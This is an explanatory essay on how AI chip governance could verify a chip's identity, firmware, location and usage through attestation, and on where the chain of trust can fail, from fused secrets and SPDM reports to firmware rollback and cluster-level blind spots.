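# How trust in AI chips, servers and data centers combines, and where it fails to

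## What does a rule on AI chips ask its hardware to prove?

Compute governance is the attempt to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through the machines that train and run it. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but the largest AI models need thousands of specialized chips that only a handful of companies make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, lists three properties that make computing power useful to regulators. It is detectable because big training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, excludable because a government can stop a sale, and quantifiable because a meter can count arithmetic operations.

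The United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China since October 2022. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that an export license is a check at the point of sale, and that afterwards neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably learn who holds the chips. In one reported case it describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

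The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. It was not yet law on December 4, 2026, but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines a mechanism broadly, covering software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. According to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), a mechanism could rely on facility inspections, attestations by the company, or location signals from the chip. Only the location signals would require the chip itself to prove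 anything. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but a congressman who cosponsors the bill says that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, privately told him it could comply.

### From the die to the data center

The innermost layer is the die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Manufacturers package it with fast memory and mount it on a board with power circuitry to make an accelerator module. Most AI accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for drawing images.

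Modules sit in a server, a computer in a flat metal case. A server for AI training commonly holds eight GPUs and two ordinary processors, the host CPUs, which run the operating system and send work to the GPUs. A general-purpose connection called PCIe joins the CPUs to the GPUs. In Nvidia's machines, a much faster connection called NVLink joins the GPUs directly to each other. Network cards connect the server to other machines. The main board also carries a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets staff manage the server remotely, including switching it on and off and replacing its firmware, even when the main processors are down. The GPUs, CPUs, network cards and BMC each run their own firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device.

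Servers sit in racks, which are tall cabinets that also hold network switches and power supplies. A data center holds many racks and supplies them with cooling and power. It also has cables to the outside, doors and guards. A cluster is a set of chips networked together for one job, and it may fill a whole building. Developers of the most advanced models typically train on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

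### What the proposals want

Some proposals require only that each chip be identifiable. Ansari describes a registry that would give every advanced chip an identifier and track it from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. A registry entry is of little use if somebody can copy the identifier onto another device, so such schemes call for a secret inside the silicon.

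Others want control over the chip's firmware. The best-known design, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), would put a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date, and block the chip from operating if they are not. Firmware matters to a regulator because other limits would be implemented in it. When someone finds a security hole in the firmware, the user would have to install the repaired version to keep using the chip.

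The same module could require an operating license, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. In a variant called offline licensing, the license authorizes a certain amount of work, and the chip uses it up as it computes. O'Gara and colleagues describe the license as a cryptographic key that expires once that amount is used, after which the owner has to obtain another. Ansari mentions a version in which an unlicensed GPU runs at 1% of its normal performance.

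Proof of location is the requirement closest to becoming law. In the usual proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply after *t* milliseconds puts the chip at most 150*t* kilometers away. If a server in Singapore gets its reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometers and therefore not in mainland China. The method gives only a maximum distance, and slow routes and congestion make that maximum larger. An operator can also delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer without getting the signing key out of the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

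Nvidia already runs a related tool, Fleet Intelligence, which monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require neoclouds (young companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use it, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from server telemetry as well as communication delays, so part of its evidence comes from the operator's own machines.

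Last, a rule may require proof of how much a chip was used, or for what. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Regulators rely on developers' own figures, and Ansari found that none of the jurisdictions surveyed had an independent technical way to check them. O'Gara and colleagues outline one, in which a meter on the chip would count clock cycles or another sign of activity inside a protected area, and the chip would sign the count. They also discuss limiting how many chips can communicate at high speed, either by fixing the members of a "pod" at assembly or by setting a cap that only an authorized body can raise. None of these mechanisms is ready for enforcement. The H100 has counters that record its operations, but its designers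 meant them for debugging, and firmware interfaces give access to them. Ansari judges that on-chip metering still needs research, while location checks in software are near-term.

### The tools of attestation

Suppose a regulator wants to know which firmware a GPU in another country is running. The usual method starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and with a sound hash function nobody can find a second file that produces the same string, so the string identifies the file. When the GPU starts, a small part of it computes and records the hash of the firmware the GPU is about to load. Engineers call this recorded hash a measurement.

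The measurement then has to cross the operator's network, where somebody could swap it for a better one. To prevent this, the device adds a digital signature, computed with a private key that it never reveals. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. The regulator also sends a fresh random number for the device to include in the signed message, so that the operator cannot replay an old answer.

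A valid signature shows only that it was made with a particular key. To tie that key to a genuine chip, the vendor issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a device it made. Vendors seldom sign every device's certificate with their most sensitive key, the root key. They use it to sign a certificate for a second key, which may be used to sign one for a third, and so on down to the chip. Anyone checking the device follows this certificate chain up to the root key, whose public half they obtained beforehand.

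The signed measurements are the evidence, and producing them is called attestation. The party that judges the evidence, the verifier, checks the signature and the certificate chain, compares each measurement with a reference value (the hash it expects of an approved component), and applies a policy to decide pass or fail. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes standards in this field, adds that the verifier must have something to grant or withhold, a condition policy writers may overlook. If the verifier only logs results where nobody checks them, attestation has no effect on security.

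Nothing measures the part that takes the first measurement, so everyone assumes that it behaves correctly. That part and whatever guards the signing key make up the root of trust. The trusted computing base is the wider set of everything that could make the guarantee false by misbehaving. Designers try to keep it small, for example by using a confidential virtual machine, which is a virtual computer that the processor's hardware isolates from the rest of the server. The Trusted Computing Group points out that the server's own operating system is then no longer part of the trusted computing base.

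A matching hash shows that the device loaded the same file that somebody approved, but not whether the file is any good. The Trusted Computing Group therefore wants hashes tied to an audit, or to public copies of the software with a log that nobody can secretly rewrite. It concedes that a log does not guarantee that anyone inspected the code.

### When the operator is the adversary

The industry built much of this for cloud computing. A customer rents a machine and wants assurance that other tenants, intruders or a curious administrator cannot read its data. The cloud company has contracts and a reputation to lose and would gain little by sending a technician to probe the circuit boards. A vendor serving that market can therefore declare physical attacks out of scope and still sell a useful product.

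Under a rule on AI chips, the operator is the party with the motive to deceive. It owns the servers, employs the technicians, controls access to the building, and can spend several years taking a machine apart. It can also buy spare chips to practice on. A guarantee that excludes physical attacks therefore gives a regulator very little assurance against an operator determined to cheat. CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Ansari thinks the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state is narrowing but still substantial. Cheating also does not always require electronics, since the Malaysian smuggler needed only a building and some patience.

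CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and the names suggest what each requires. An operator who cheats covertly fears discovery, so it may be enough for chips to be tamper-evident, meaning that any interference leaves a lasting mark for an inspector to find. If an operator doesn't care about being caught, the hardware itself has to resist tampering. CNAS proposes starting with licenses in firmware, then moving to tamper evidence and finally to full tamper-proofing. Closing the main gaps would take leading firms an estimated 18 months to 4 years. Ansari sets tamper evidence as the standard even for treaties, by analogy with nuclear inspections. Both proposals rely on site visits, and CNAS says its on-chip scheme would need ownership tracking and, where required, some inspections.

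### One server and one claim

The operator of a server with two CPUs and eight GPUs might tell a regulator: *these eight genuine GPUs run approved firmware, stand at site S, and do not serve a training run above the threshold.* This claim contains five assertions, and evidence for them could come from different layers.

| Part of the claim | Layer that could vouch for it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
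| "genuine" | Each GPU, with a key that the vendor certified | Whether somebody has extracted or stolen a key |
| "these eight" | The server, whose CPUs can list the devices attached to them | Whether the CPUs' own software is honest |
| "run approved firmware" | Each GPU's root of trust, against reference values | Whether the approved firmware has flaws |
| "stand at site S" | The GPU, for a maximum distance; the data center or an inspector, for the address | Whether the chips move after the check |
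| "do not serve a training run above the threshold" | No single layer | What the rest of the cluster is doing |

The second row is easy to miss. Eight valid signatures show that eight genuine GPUs answered, but the GPUs could be in eight different machines. A GPU's certificate identifies the chip but not the machine it is in, so evidence that the GPUs are together has to come from the server.

The timing method could place the GPUs at Site S within a few hundred kilometers, which may satisfy an export rule about countries, but it cannot distinguish one warehouse from the next. To confirm an address, a regulator needs evidence from the building, such as an inspection, an inventory, or a record tying serial numbers to racks. Much of that evidence comes from the operator unless the regulator sends its own people.

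The last part differs in kind from the others because no single server of this sort is going to break the rule alone. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so eight of them working without a pause would need about 40 years to reach the European threshold of 10^25. An accurate meter on each GPU would show nothing alarming. A violation would consist in this server working together with thousands of others, and its parts hold only local information about that. O'Gara and colleagues note that a host CPU has information about the connections of its own server but may have none about the layout of the cluster, and that network cards and switches have information only about the devices directly attached to them. An operator could also spread one training run over several data centers or cloud companies, and then even a complete map of the building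 at site S would miss most of it.

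## When does a guarantee at one layer depend on another?

Every security guarantee depends on assumptions. For example, the guarantee that a GPU in the server at site S runs approved firmware depends on at least these: the GPU's private key has never left the chip, the vendor has issued certificates only to chips it made, the code that takes the first measurement works as designed, and the regulator has the right reference value. If any of these is false, the regulator can receive a valid signature from a GPU that runs unapproved firmware.

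Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) give an example of a full list in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*. Their system is a Linux computer that filters email passing between two networks and reports on its own state to a remote verifier. They allow for an attacker who logs in with full administrator rights, restarts the machine in any state, and corrupts the kernel, the core of the operating system, while it runs. They assume that this attacker cannot alter the hardware or the boot firmware, even before delivery, and cannot time a quick corruption of the kernel to coincide with an attestation request. Within those limits, they tested the system by loading a ready-made malicious module into the kernel, which the next measurement detected. They also replaced the parts of the email filter with malicious versions, one at a time, and the protocol detected that too. The security chip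 was emulated in software, so the tests did not cover attacks on the chip itself.

### Discharging an assumption

Engineers combine such conditional guarantees by assume-guarantee reasoning. Suppose part 1 guarantees A on its own, and part 2 guarantees G as long as A holds. Then the two together guarantee G, and A no longer has to be assumed because part 1 guarantees it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), proposes that AI chips check their own compliance. This requires secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. Secure boot is of little use if the operator can secretly disable it, so the paper requires it to be at least tamper-evident, with random inspections to look for signs of tampering. The chip's guarantee assumes that nobody has tampered with it. Inspections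 replace that assumption with two others, that the inspectors see every chip and that they recognize the signs of tampering.

The method fails if nobody discharges an assumption. Thomas and colleagues trust the boot firmware because nothing runs before it that could measure it. That is sensible for an organization protecting its own email filter, but at site S the boot firmware is among the things the operator is best placed to replace. The threshold part of the claim has the same gap, since nothing in this server can discharge an assumption about other servers.

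Combining guarantees also fails if two parts each assume the other. "A holds if B holds" and "B holds if A holds" are both true when A and B are both false, so together they don't establish either A or B. Thomas and colleagues found this circularity in their own design. Their measuring tool checks the kernel but gets its data from the kernel, and a kernel function checks that the tool's file is the right one. They demonstrated that a corrupted kernel can switch that function off, after which an attacker could replace the tool with a dummy that always reports good health. Their assumptions exclude attackers this skilled, but they recommend running the tool in a separate virtual machine that reads the kernel's memory from outside, as an older version did.

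Two parts can safely depend on each other if both start out sound and each stays sound as long as the other was sound a moment earlier. This also requires that nobody interferes from outside, but an operator who means to cheat can do so.

### Beneath and beside

A GPU depends on its boot firmware, power supply and memory, and whoever controls these can make correct code misbehave. For example, a well-timed dip in voltage can make a chip skip an instruction, possibly the one that rejects a bad signature. The GPU also depends on the baseboard management controller (BMC), which has control over power and firmware.

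A GPU's guarantee also depends on the parts beside it, such as the host CPU, the network card and the verification service, any of which can undermine it even when the GPU itself works correctly. Baker and colleagues describe a malicious CPU that feeds unlogged instructions to a compliant AI chip, and clusters in which malicious chips exchange data without logging it. A verification service that returned "pass" for everything would make the checks on every GPU useless, even if nobody had tampered with the GPUs.

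A guarantee that depends on a neighbor needs a different remedy from one that depends on a lower layer. A GPU can check a neighbor across a connection, and Baker and colleagues suggest that compliant chips require a certificate, signed by the verifier, from every other chip in the cluster. A GPU cannot check the layers it runs on this way, because the check would run on those same layers. Checking them takes either an earlier measurement from a still lower layer or an inspector.

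### The tree for the server at site S

The assumptions behind the whole claim form a tree:

```
The claim about the server at site S
|
+-- "genuine"
|     1. No GPU's private key has left its chip
|     2. Nobody has stolen or misused the vendor's
|        certificate keys
+-- "these eight"
|     3. The host's software lists its GPUs truthfully
|          (beneath it: host boot firmware, BMC)
+-- "run approved firmware"
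|     4. Each GPU's boot code measures what it loads
|     5. The verifier has the right reference values
|        and applies them
|     (also 1 and 2)
+-- "stand at site S"
|     6. The inspector's record is true and still current
+-- "do not serve a training run above the threshold"
      7. The other servers are not part of such a run
```

A cut set is a set of failures that together let a false claim through, and it is minimal if every failure in it is necessary. In this tree the claim needs all seven assumptions, so each assumption's failure is a minimal cut set by itself. Larger minimal sets appear only where two pieces of evidence cover the same point. For example, to pass off GPUs in another country as GPUs at site S, an operator would have to defeat both the inspector's record and the timing check. But if it defeats the timing check by extracting a GPU's key, it has already broken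 assumption 1, so the inspector's record does not raise the number of failures needed.

Breaking a claim costs as much as breaking its cheapest minimal cut set. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker can break a claim by extracting a GPU's key for $2 million, fooling the inspector for $300,000 or corrupting the host's software for $40,000. The claim then costs $40,000 to break, even if the vendor doubles the protection of the key. If hardening the host raises the cost of corrupting it to $500,000, the claim costs $300,000 to break, and the inspector becomes the weak point.

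Confidence also usually falls when assumptions are combined. Assumptions 1 to 5 support the part of the claim that signed evidence could cover, that these eight genuine GPUs run approved firmware. If each is 95% likely to hold, independently of the others, the probability that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Making one of them certain raises the figure only to 81%. To have 95% confidence in all five together, a regulator would need about 99% confidence in each. If the assumptions are each 95% likely but not independent, the probability that all five hold could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how much their failures overlap.

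These percentages measure the regulator's uncertainty about the system. They don't apply independently to each attempt by the operator, because an operator who finds a false assumption can exploit it every time.

### Thompson's compiler

The history of Assumption 5 includes an attack that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler translates the source code that people write into the binary code that a machine runs. Thompson altered one so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a password known to him. Anybody reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which detected the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the result. After compiling this version once and installing the binary, he could delete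 every trace from the source. The clean source, compiled with the installed compiler, then produced another bugged compiler.

A regulator might read the source code of the GPUs' firmware, find nothing wrong, and take as its reference value the hash of the file that the vendor's compiler produces. If that compiler inserts a back door, the approved hash is that of the firmware with the back door, and all eight GPUs match it. The regulator could compile the source itself and compare the files, provided that compiling the same source always produces the same file. It would then depend on its own compiler rather than the vendor's.

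Thompson expected such bugs to get harder to find at lower levels, and thought a well-installed one in a processor's microcode would be almost impossible to detect. Baker and colleagues apply this point to assumption 4, since firmware that helps measure itself might report a clean measurement of malicious code. They think attestation should still catch cruder tampering. For the harder cases, they propose stripping the chip layer by layer and scanning the memory that holds the first startup code. This destroys the chip, so a regulator could only do it to a sample.

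### Secure parts, insecure whole

Thompson's attack needs a bad component, but Daryl McCullough's work in the 1980s concerned systems whose components all meet their specification. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines whether security survives when systems are connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a later report that McCullough co-wrote, works through a case in which it does not.

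Two machines, A and B, handle secret and public messages. A machine is secure if someone who sees only the public messages can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs. Each machine counts the secret messages that enter or leave it until a public stop signal, then publicly announces whether the count is odd or even. Each is secure on its own because it can send a secret message at any time, so its secret inputs alone don't determine whether the count is odd or even.

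When the two machines are connected so that each receives the other's secret outputs and A's stop signal also stops B, every message between them enters both counts. If no secret message came from outside, the two announcements must agree. An observer who hears "odd" from A and "even" from B therefore learns that an outside secret message arrived, which neither machine would have revealed alone.

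A stricter property called restrictiveness fixes this. Roughly, a secret input may not change anything in the machine that affects its later public behavior. B breaks this rule, because a secret message just before the stop signal changes what B announces. McCullough (1990) showed in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* that restrictive systems form a restrictive whole when connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference, a related property, is also preserved when the parts are connected without feedback. This result does not cover a host CPU and a GPU, because they send each other messages all the time.

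The theorem is about secrets, and it matters for verification because operators will not accept a scheme that exposes their models. Suppose the GPUs and the network cards at site S each sign a count of their activity, and the operator is satisfied that neither count reveals anything about its model. The regulator, which holds both counts, might still learn something about the model by comparing them.

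The lesson applies more loosely to the claim itself. "Genuine" and "run approved firmware" are true of eight GPUs exactly when they are true of each one, so no theorem is needed to combine them. "These eight" and the threshold differ because they describe how the parts are arranged.

### Recent or deep

If a verifier must rely on parts that an attacker might have corrupted, the order of checking matters. *Confining Adversary Actions via Measurement* (Rowe, 2016) proves how much it matters. Its example is a virus checker that scans a computer. One tool checks the virus checker, another checks the kernel beneath it, and a hardware root of trust measures both tools at startup.

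If the verifier gets the virus scan before checking the virus checker, an attacker can corrupt the checker months ahead, let it report a clean scan, and restore it just before it is checked. Only the restoration has to be quick, and that is probably easier than the original break-in. This attack fails if the verifier works from the bottom up, checking the kernel and the virus checker before the scan. Even then, the target can be corrupt although every measurement looks good. By Rowe's theorem, the attacker must in that case have corrupted either one of the target's direct dependencies after that dependency was measured, or something deeper. Rowe calls this "recent or deep".

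The theorem requires that no dependencies be circular, though Rowe concedes that circular dependencies are "surprisingly common in production systems". It also assumes that a sound measurer never misses a corruption, and it does not cover a corrupt root of trust. The verifier must also be able to tell the order of the measurements, but some ways of storing them let an attacker make the wrong order look right. Rowe's companion paper, *Bundling Evidence for Layered Attestation*, addresses that problem.

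At site S, the theorem applies most directly to "these eight". The regulator should check the host's kernel before asking for the list of GPUs. In the reverse order, the operator could send a false list from a corrupted kernel and repair the kernel before the check. If the kernel is checked first, the operator has to corrupt it between the check and the sending of the list, or corrupt something beneath it. The prototype of Thomas and colleagues took 5.48 seconds on average for a complete attestation, so on a system like theirs, an attack made after the kernel check would have to fit into about that time.

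Unlike an outside intruder, an operator can see a regulator's request coming and delay it, because the request arrives over the operator's own network. This makes the operator much like the attacker Thomas and colleagues excluded. A regulator can respond by setting a time limit on replies, but the limit doesn't help against a deep attack, because the operator can prepare long before the request arrives.

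The theorem helps less with the GPU's firmware. The GPU's root of trust measures the firmware directly, so there is nothing deeper to check. The measurement is also taken only at startup, so an operator could start with approved firmware, answer the regulator, and restart with something else. Baker and colleagues list countermeasures: queries at random times that require a fast answer, a counter inside the chip that advances whenever it runs unapproved firmware, and electricity meters that would show an interruption. Each adds another assumption to the tree. For example, the meters would be in the operator's building, so the regulator would have to assume that the operator had not tampered with them.

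## How does a chip prove its identity and firmware?

The tree for site S assumes that each GPU's private key has never left the chip and that the GPU's boot code measures what it loads. Chip makers connect these two assumptions by deriving the key that signs reports from both a secret in the chip and the firmware that the chip has just measured. A GPU that starts with different firmware therefore signs with a different key.

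### A secret in the fuses

During manufacture, the chip maker writes a random number into fuses on the die. A fuse is a tiny link that a current can change once and nothing can change back, so the number lasts as long as the chip. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), a standard that engineers shorten to DICE, describes how to use it. Only one small piece of startup logic, the engine, may read the secret. At every reset the engine does the following:

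1. It hashes the first piece of firmware that is going to run.
2. It combines that hash with the secret, using a function that nobody can run backwards.
3. It blocks access to the secret and erases any copies from memory.
4. It starts the firmware and hands it the combined value.

The combined value can be as simple as H(secret ‖ H(firmware)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The device derives its signing keys from this value. If an operator replaces the firmware, the replacement receives a different value and can't recover the secret, so it can't sign as the original. This holds only while the original firmware keeps its value private. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a device that leaks the value may be open to impersonation.

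The engine does not measure itself. Some manufacturers can update it after sale, and an update should normally leave the combined value unchanged, so a verifier would see no sign of the change. Depending on how the factory installs the secret, the manufacturer or even the owner may also know it. An owner who knew the secret could imitate the chip in software, so a regulator would need to find out how each vendor installs the secret.

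The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, describes a safeguard against theft of a chip's factory secret in transit. In Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, the operator can program its own random bits into the chip on arrival, and the chip derives a second identity key from those bits and the factory secret. A thief who has only the factory secret can't compute that key. This protects the operator from the supply chain. For a regulator, who wants protection from the operator, somebody else would have to program the bits and keep them secret.

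Firmware usually loads in several stages, and DICE covers them all. In the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public review, each stage measures the next and signs a statement about it, so trust in any stage depends on every earlier stage. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* shows the resulting certificates for the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. One certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable code, and the next contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards.

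### From startup to a signed report

Nvidia publishes little about how its GPUs prove their identity and firmware. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the process on an H100 by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the GPU and comparing them with the company's patents. Some details are still uncertain, including which of the chip's security processors produces the attestation report.

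The H100 starts with secure boot. Code in read-only memory checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware of the first security processor, and on some boards a separate root-of-trust chip checks it too. The Nvidia driver, which runs on the host CPU and operates the GPU, then sends in more firmware, and the GPU checks the signature on each piece before running it. Secure boot can stop bad firmware, but Nvidia has signed many versions, so a verifier also needs to know which one is running. Measurement provides this by recording which firmware the GPU loaded, though it doesn't block any.

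Each H100 leaves the factory with a unique device identity key in its fuses. At startup, the GPU combines its fused secret with firmware measurements to produce a second key pair, the attestation key, and signs the public half with the device identity key. It then signs its attestation reports with the attestation key. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system tested on the later H200, describes the same arrangement.

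The identity key is safe from software outside the GPU's security processor, but Nvidia's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's package and probe the silicon. Gu and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. An operator with hundreds of spare GPUs could accept losing some, but each successful attack would reveal only one GPU's key.

To request a report, the driver uses a common protocol called SPDM. The *SPDM Specification*, published by the industry association DMTF, defines how one component requests certificates and measurements from another. The two components first agree on a protocol version and cryptographic algorithms. The requester then sends a random 32-byte number, and the device returns its measurements with a signature that also covers this number. The same protocol can set up an encrypted session, which Nvidia uses for traffic between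 the CPU and the GPU.

A verifier needs five certificates to connect the attestation key to Nvidia:

| Certificate | Key that signed it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | This GPU's device identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | Nvidia's provisioner key | The GPU |
| Provisioner | Nvidia's model key | The driver |
| Model | Nvidia's root key | The driver |
| Root | Nvidia's root key | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

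Without this substitution, a corrupted driver could supply a false root and a whole chain to match. With a genuine root certificate, the verifier can safely take the others from an untrusted driver, since the driver can withhold certificates but can't forge them without Nvidia's keys. The verifier also uses an online Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. These checks rely on nobody having stolen the keys at the top of the chain.

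### Comparing 64 records

The H100's report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board. The verifier uses these versions to fetch two files of reference values from Nvidia, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It checks the files' signatures, again using its own copy of the root certificate, and compares the records with the allowed values. If any record doesn't match, the GPU is not in the expected state.

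Nvidia's reference service is public. *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a wiki page from the internet standards body IETF, shows a simple query that returns a list of files for GPUs, network cards and switches. A regulator could therefore compare a chip's records with Nvidia's reference values itself, but it would learn less than the number of records suggests, because DMTF lets vendors decide what records 1 to 239 measure. Unless Nvidia explains them, a regulator can confirm that a record matches without knowing what it measures.

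The names of measurements can be misleading. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that verification still passed after they modified the part of the driver that runs in the operating system's kernel. According to the thread, the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and Nvidia's attestation doesn't check the driver itself. Evidence about the driver has to come from the host CPU.

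A program on the machine that uses the GPU can verify the evidence locally, or the machine can send the evidence to Nvidia's attestation service. Intel describes a setup in which that service checks the GPU and a separate Intel service checks the CPU. Local verification suits a cloud customer, who runs the program inside a confidential virtual machine and wants the answer there. A regulator can't rely on a local check, because the operator could edit the program to print "pass". The regulator needs the signed report and certificates, so that it can check them on its own computers or send them to Nvidia. Either way, it depends on Nvidia for the reference values and the list of revoked certificates.

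### What a pass leaves out

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results that Nvidia's verifiers return. These include whether the certificates are valid, the random number and measurements match, secure boot is on, and debugging is off. They also include the hardware model, an identifier for the GPU, and its driver and VBIOS versions. For the server at site S, a pass is good evidence that its GPUs are "genuine" and, with some qualifications, that they "run approved firmware".

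The list doesn't cover the chip's owner, location or workload. The smuggled chips that passed through Malaysia were genuine, and moving a chip across a border doesn't change its firmware. A regulator could look up a GPU's identifier in a registry of owners, but somebody would have to keep the registry accurate. The measurements cover the GPU's firmware and configuration but not customers' programs, so they can be the same whether the GPU is training a model, running a chatbot or idle.

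Many rented GPUs can't give their customers a vendor report. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tests a program that instead times memory reads from each of the GPU's processing units and uses the pattern of delays as a fingerprint. Over six hours at full load, the typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles. The fingerprint separated two GPUs perfectly, but they were different products, so the test doesn't show that the method can tell one H100 from another. The paper combines the fingerprint with network timing from 169 internet probes, one of which was discarded for reporting an impossible time. The other 168 placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center, compared with bounds of several hundred kilometers in the simple scheme with one server.

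Alpay and Alpay limit their claims to cooperative hosts. Unlike a private key, the pattern of delays isn't secret, so an operator who controls the machine could record it and might be able to play it back. The method could help a customer who suspects a careless or dishonest reseller, but it would be weak evidence if the operator were trying to evade a rule.

### A fresh signature on an old measurement

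The random number in a request shows that the signature is new, but not that the measurements are. Under SPDM, a device declares whether it can recompute its measurements on demand. If it can't, it may return the hashes it computed at its last reset, and a verifier that wants new ones has to get the device reset. Nvidia lists signed measurements among the capabilities of its network devices, but not fresh ones. A card that has been running for six months could therefore sign a six-month-old hash today. For GPUs, Nvidia calls the values in the report "runtime measurements", but doesn't say when the GPU computed them.

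Engineers call hashes taken as firmware loads "load-time claims", as opposed to run-time claims about what the firmware is doing now. An attacker who exploits a bug in running firmware can take it over without changing the stored file, so later reports may still contain the same good hashes. Recomputing the hashes from memory would expose altered code but miss an attack that corrupts only the data the code works on. The Trusted Computing Group draft includes a flag for firmware that the device doesn't measure after loading, so the verifier can at least know that the gap exists.

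A regulator could demand a restart before each report, but this would interrupt whatever the GPUs are doing. The restart would clear many attacks on running firmware, but the operator could repeat the attack a minute later. A record of what happened between reports would help, and SPDM can include a little of this information. DMTF defines fields for the current state of a device's debug mode, whether invasive debugging has been active since the last reset, and whether it has ever been active since the device left manufacturing. Nvidia's list for GPUs reports only whether debugging is enabled.

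### Old firmware with a valid signature

Suppose version 5 of a GPU's firmware has a flaw that lets the operator switch off a usage meter, and version 6 fixes it. Nvidia's signature on version 5 is still mathematically valid, so secure boot may still accept it. Attestation may not catch the old firmware either, because the report correctly gives the version as 5 and the measurements match the reference values the verifier fetches for that version.

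Ordinary customers want the repair, so for them an attacker who reinstalls the old version is an intruder. Under a rule on AI chips, the operator may prefer version 5 because it has the hole. Licensing and metering would both run in firmware, so an operator who can reinstall any signed version can use every hole ever found in either.

One remedy is for the verifier to refuse old versions. Nvidia can suspend the certificate for a set of reference values, which produces a warning in the verifier's results. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the status of the reference values for each supported combination of versions. A regulator's policy would have to set a minimum version and say whether a warning counts as a failure. Even then, the operator could run version 6 for the check and restart with version 5 afterwards.

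The chip therefore has to refuse the old version, a feature called rollback protection. The vendor gives each release a security version number and raises it only when a release fixes a serious security flaw. Fuses in the chip store the lowest number it will accept. Raising that minimum means burning more fuses, which nobody can undo. Nvidia's *bootloader ratcheting* describes such a scheme for its automotive chips. Nvidia burns one set of fuses on the production line, and software can't change them. A second set belongs to the company that builds the chips into its product. The minimum for Nvidia's own firmware is the sum of the values in the two sets.

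There is less public evidence for AI servers. Nvidia doesn't support downgrading the firmware on its H100-generation eight-GPU boards to version 1.7.1 or earlier after 1.8.0 or later has been installed. This may mean that the hardware blocks the downgrade, or only that Nvidia won't help with it. More detail is available for the separate root-of-trust chips that guard other parts of the server, including the BMC and the CPU's firmware. According to Nvidia's *eRoT Measurements*, their reports contain hashes of the anti-rollback fuses, along with the security version numbers of the firmware in both the active and spare slots. A verifier could use these to check that the fuses are set as expected and that the spare slot doesn't hold an older version.

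The CNAS design, which blocks chips with outdated firmware, could force an operator to install version 6, which fuses can't do. If installing version 6 also burns the fuses, one successful check permanently rules out version 5 on that GPU.

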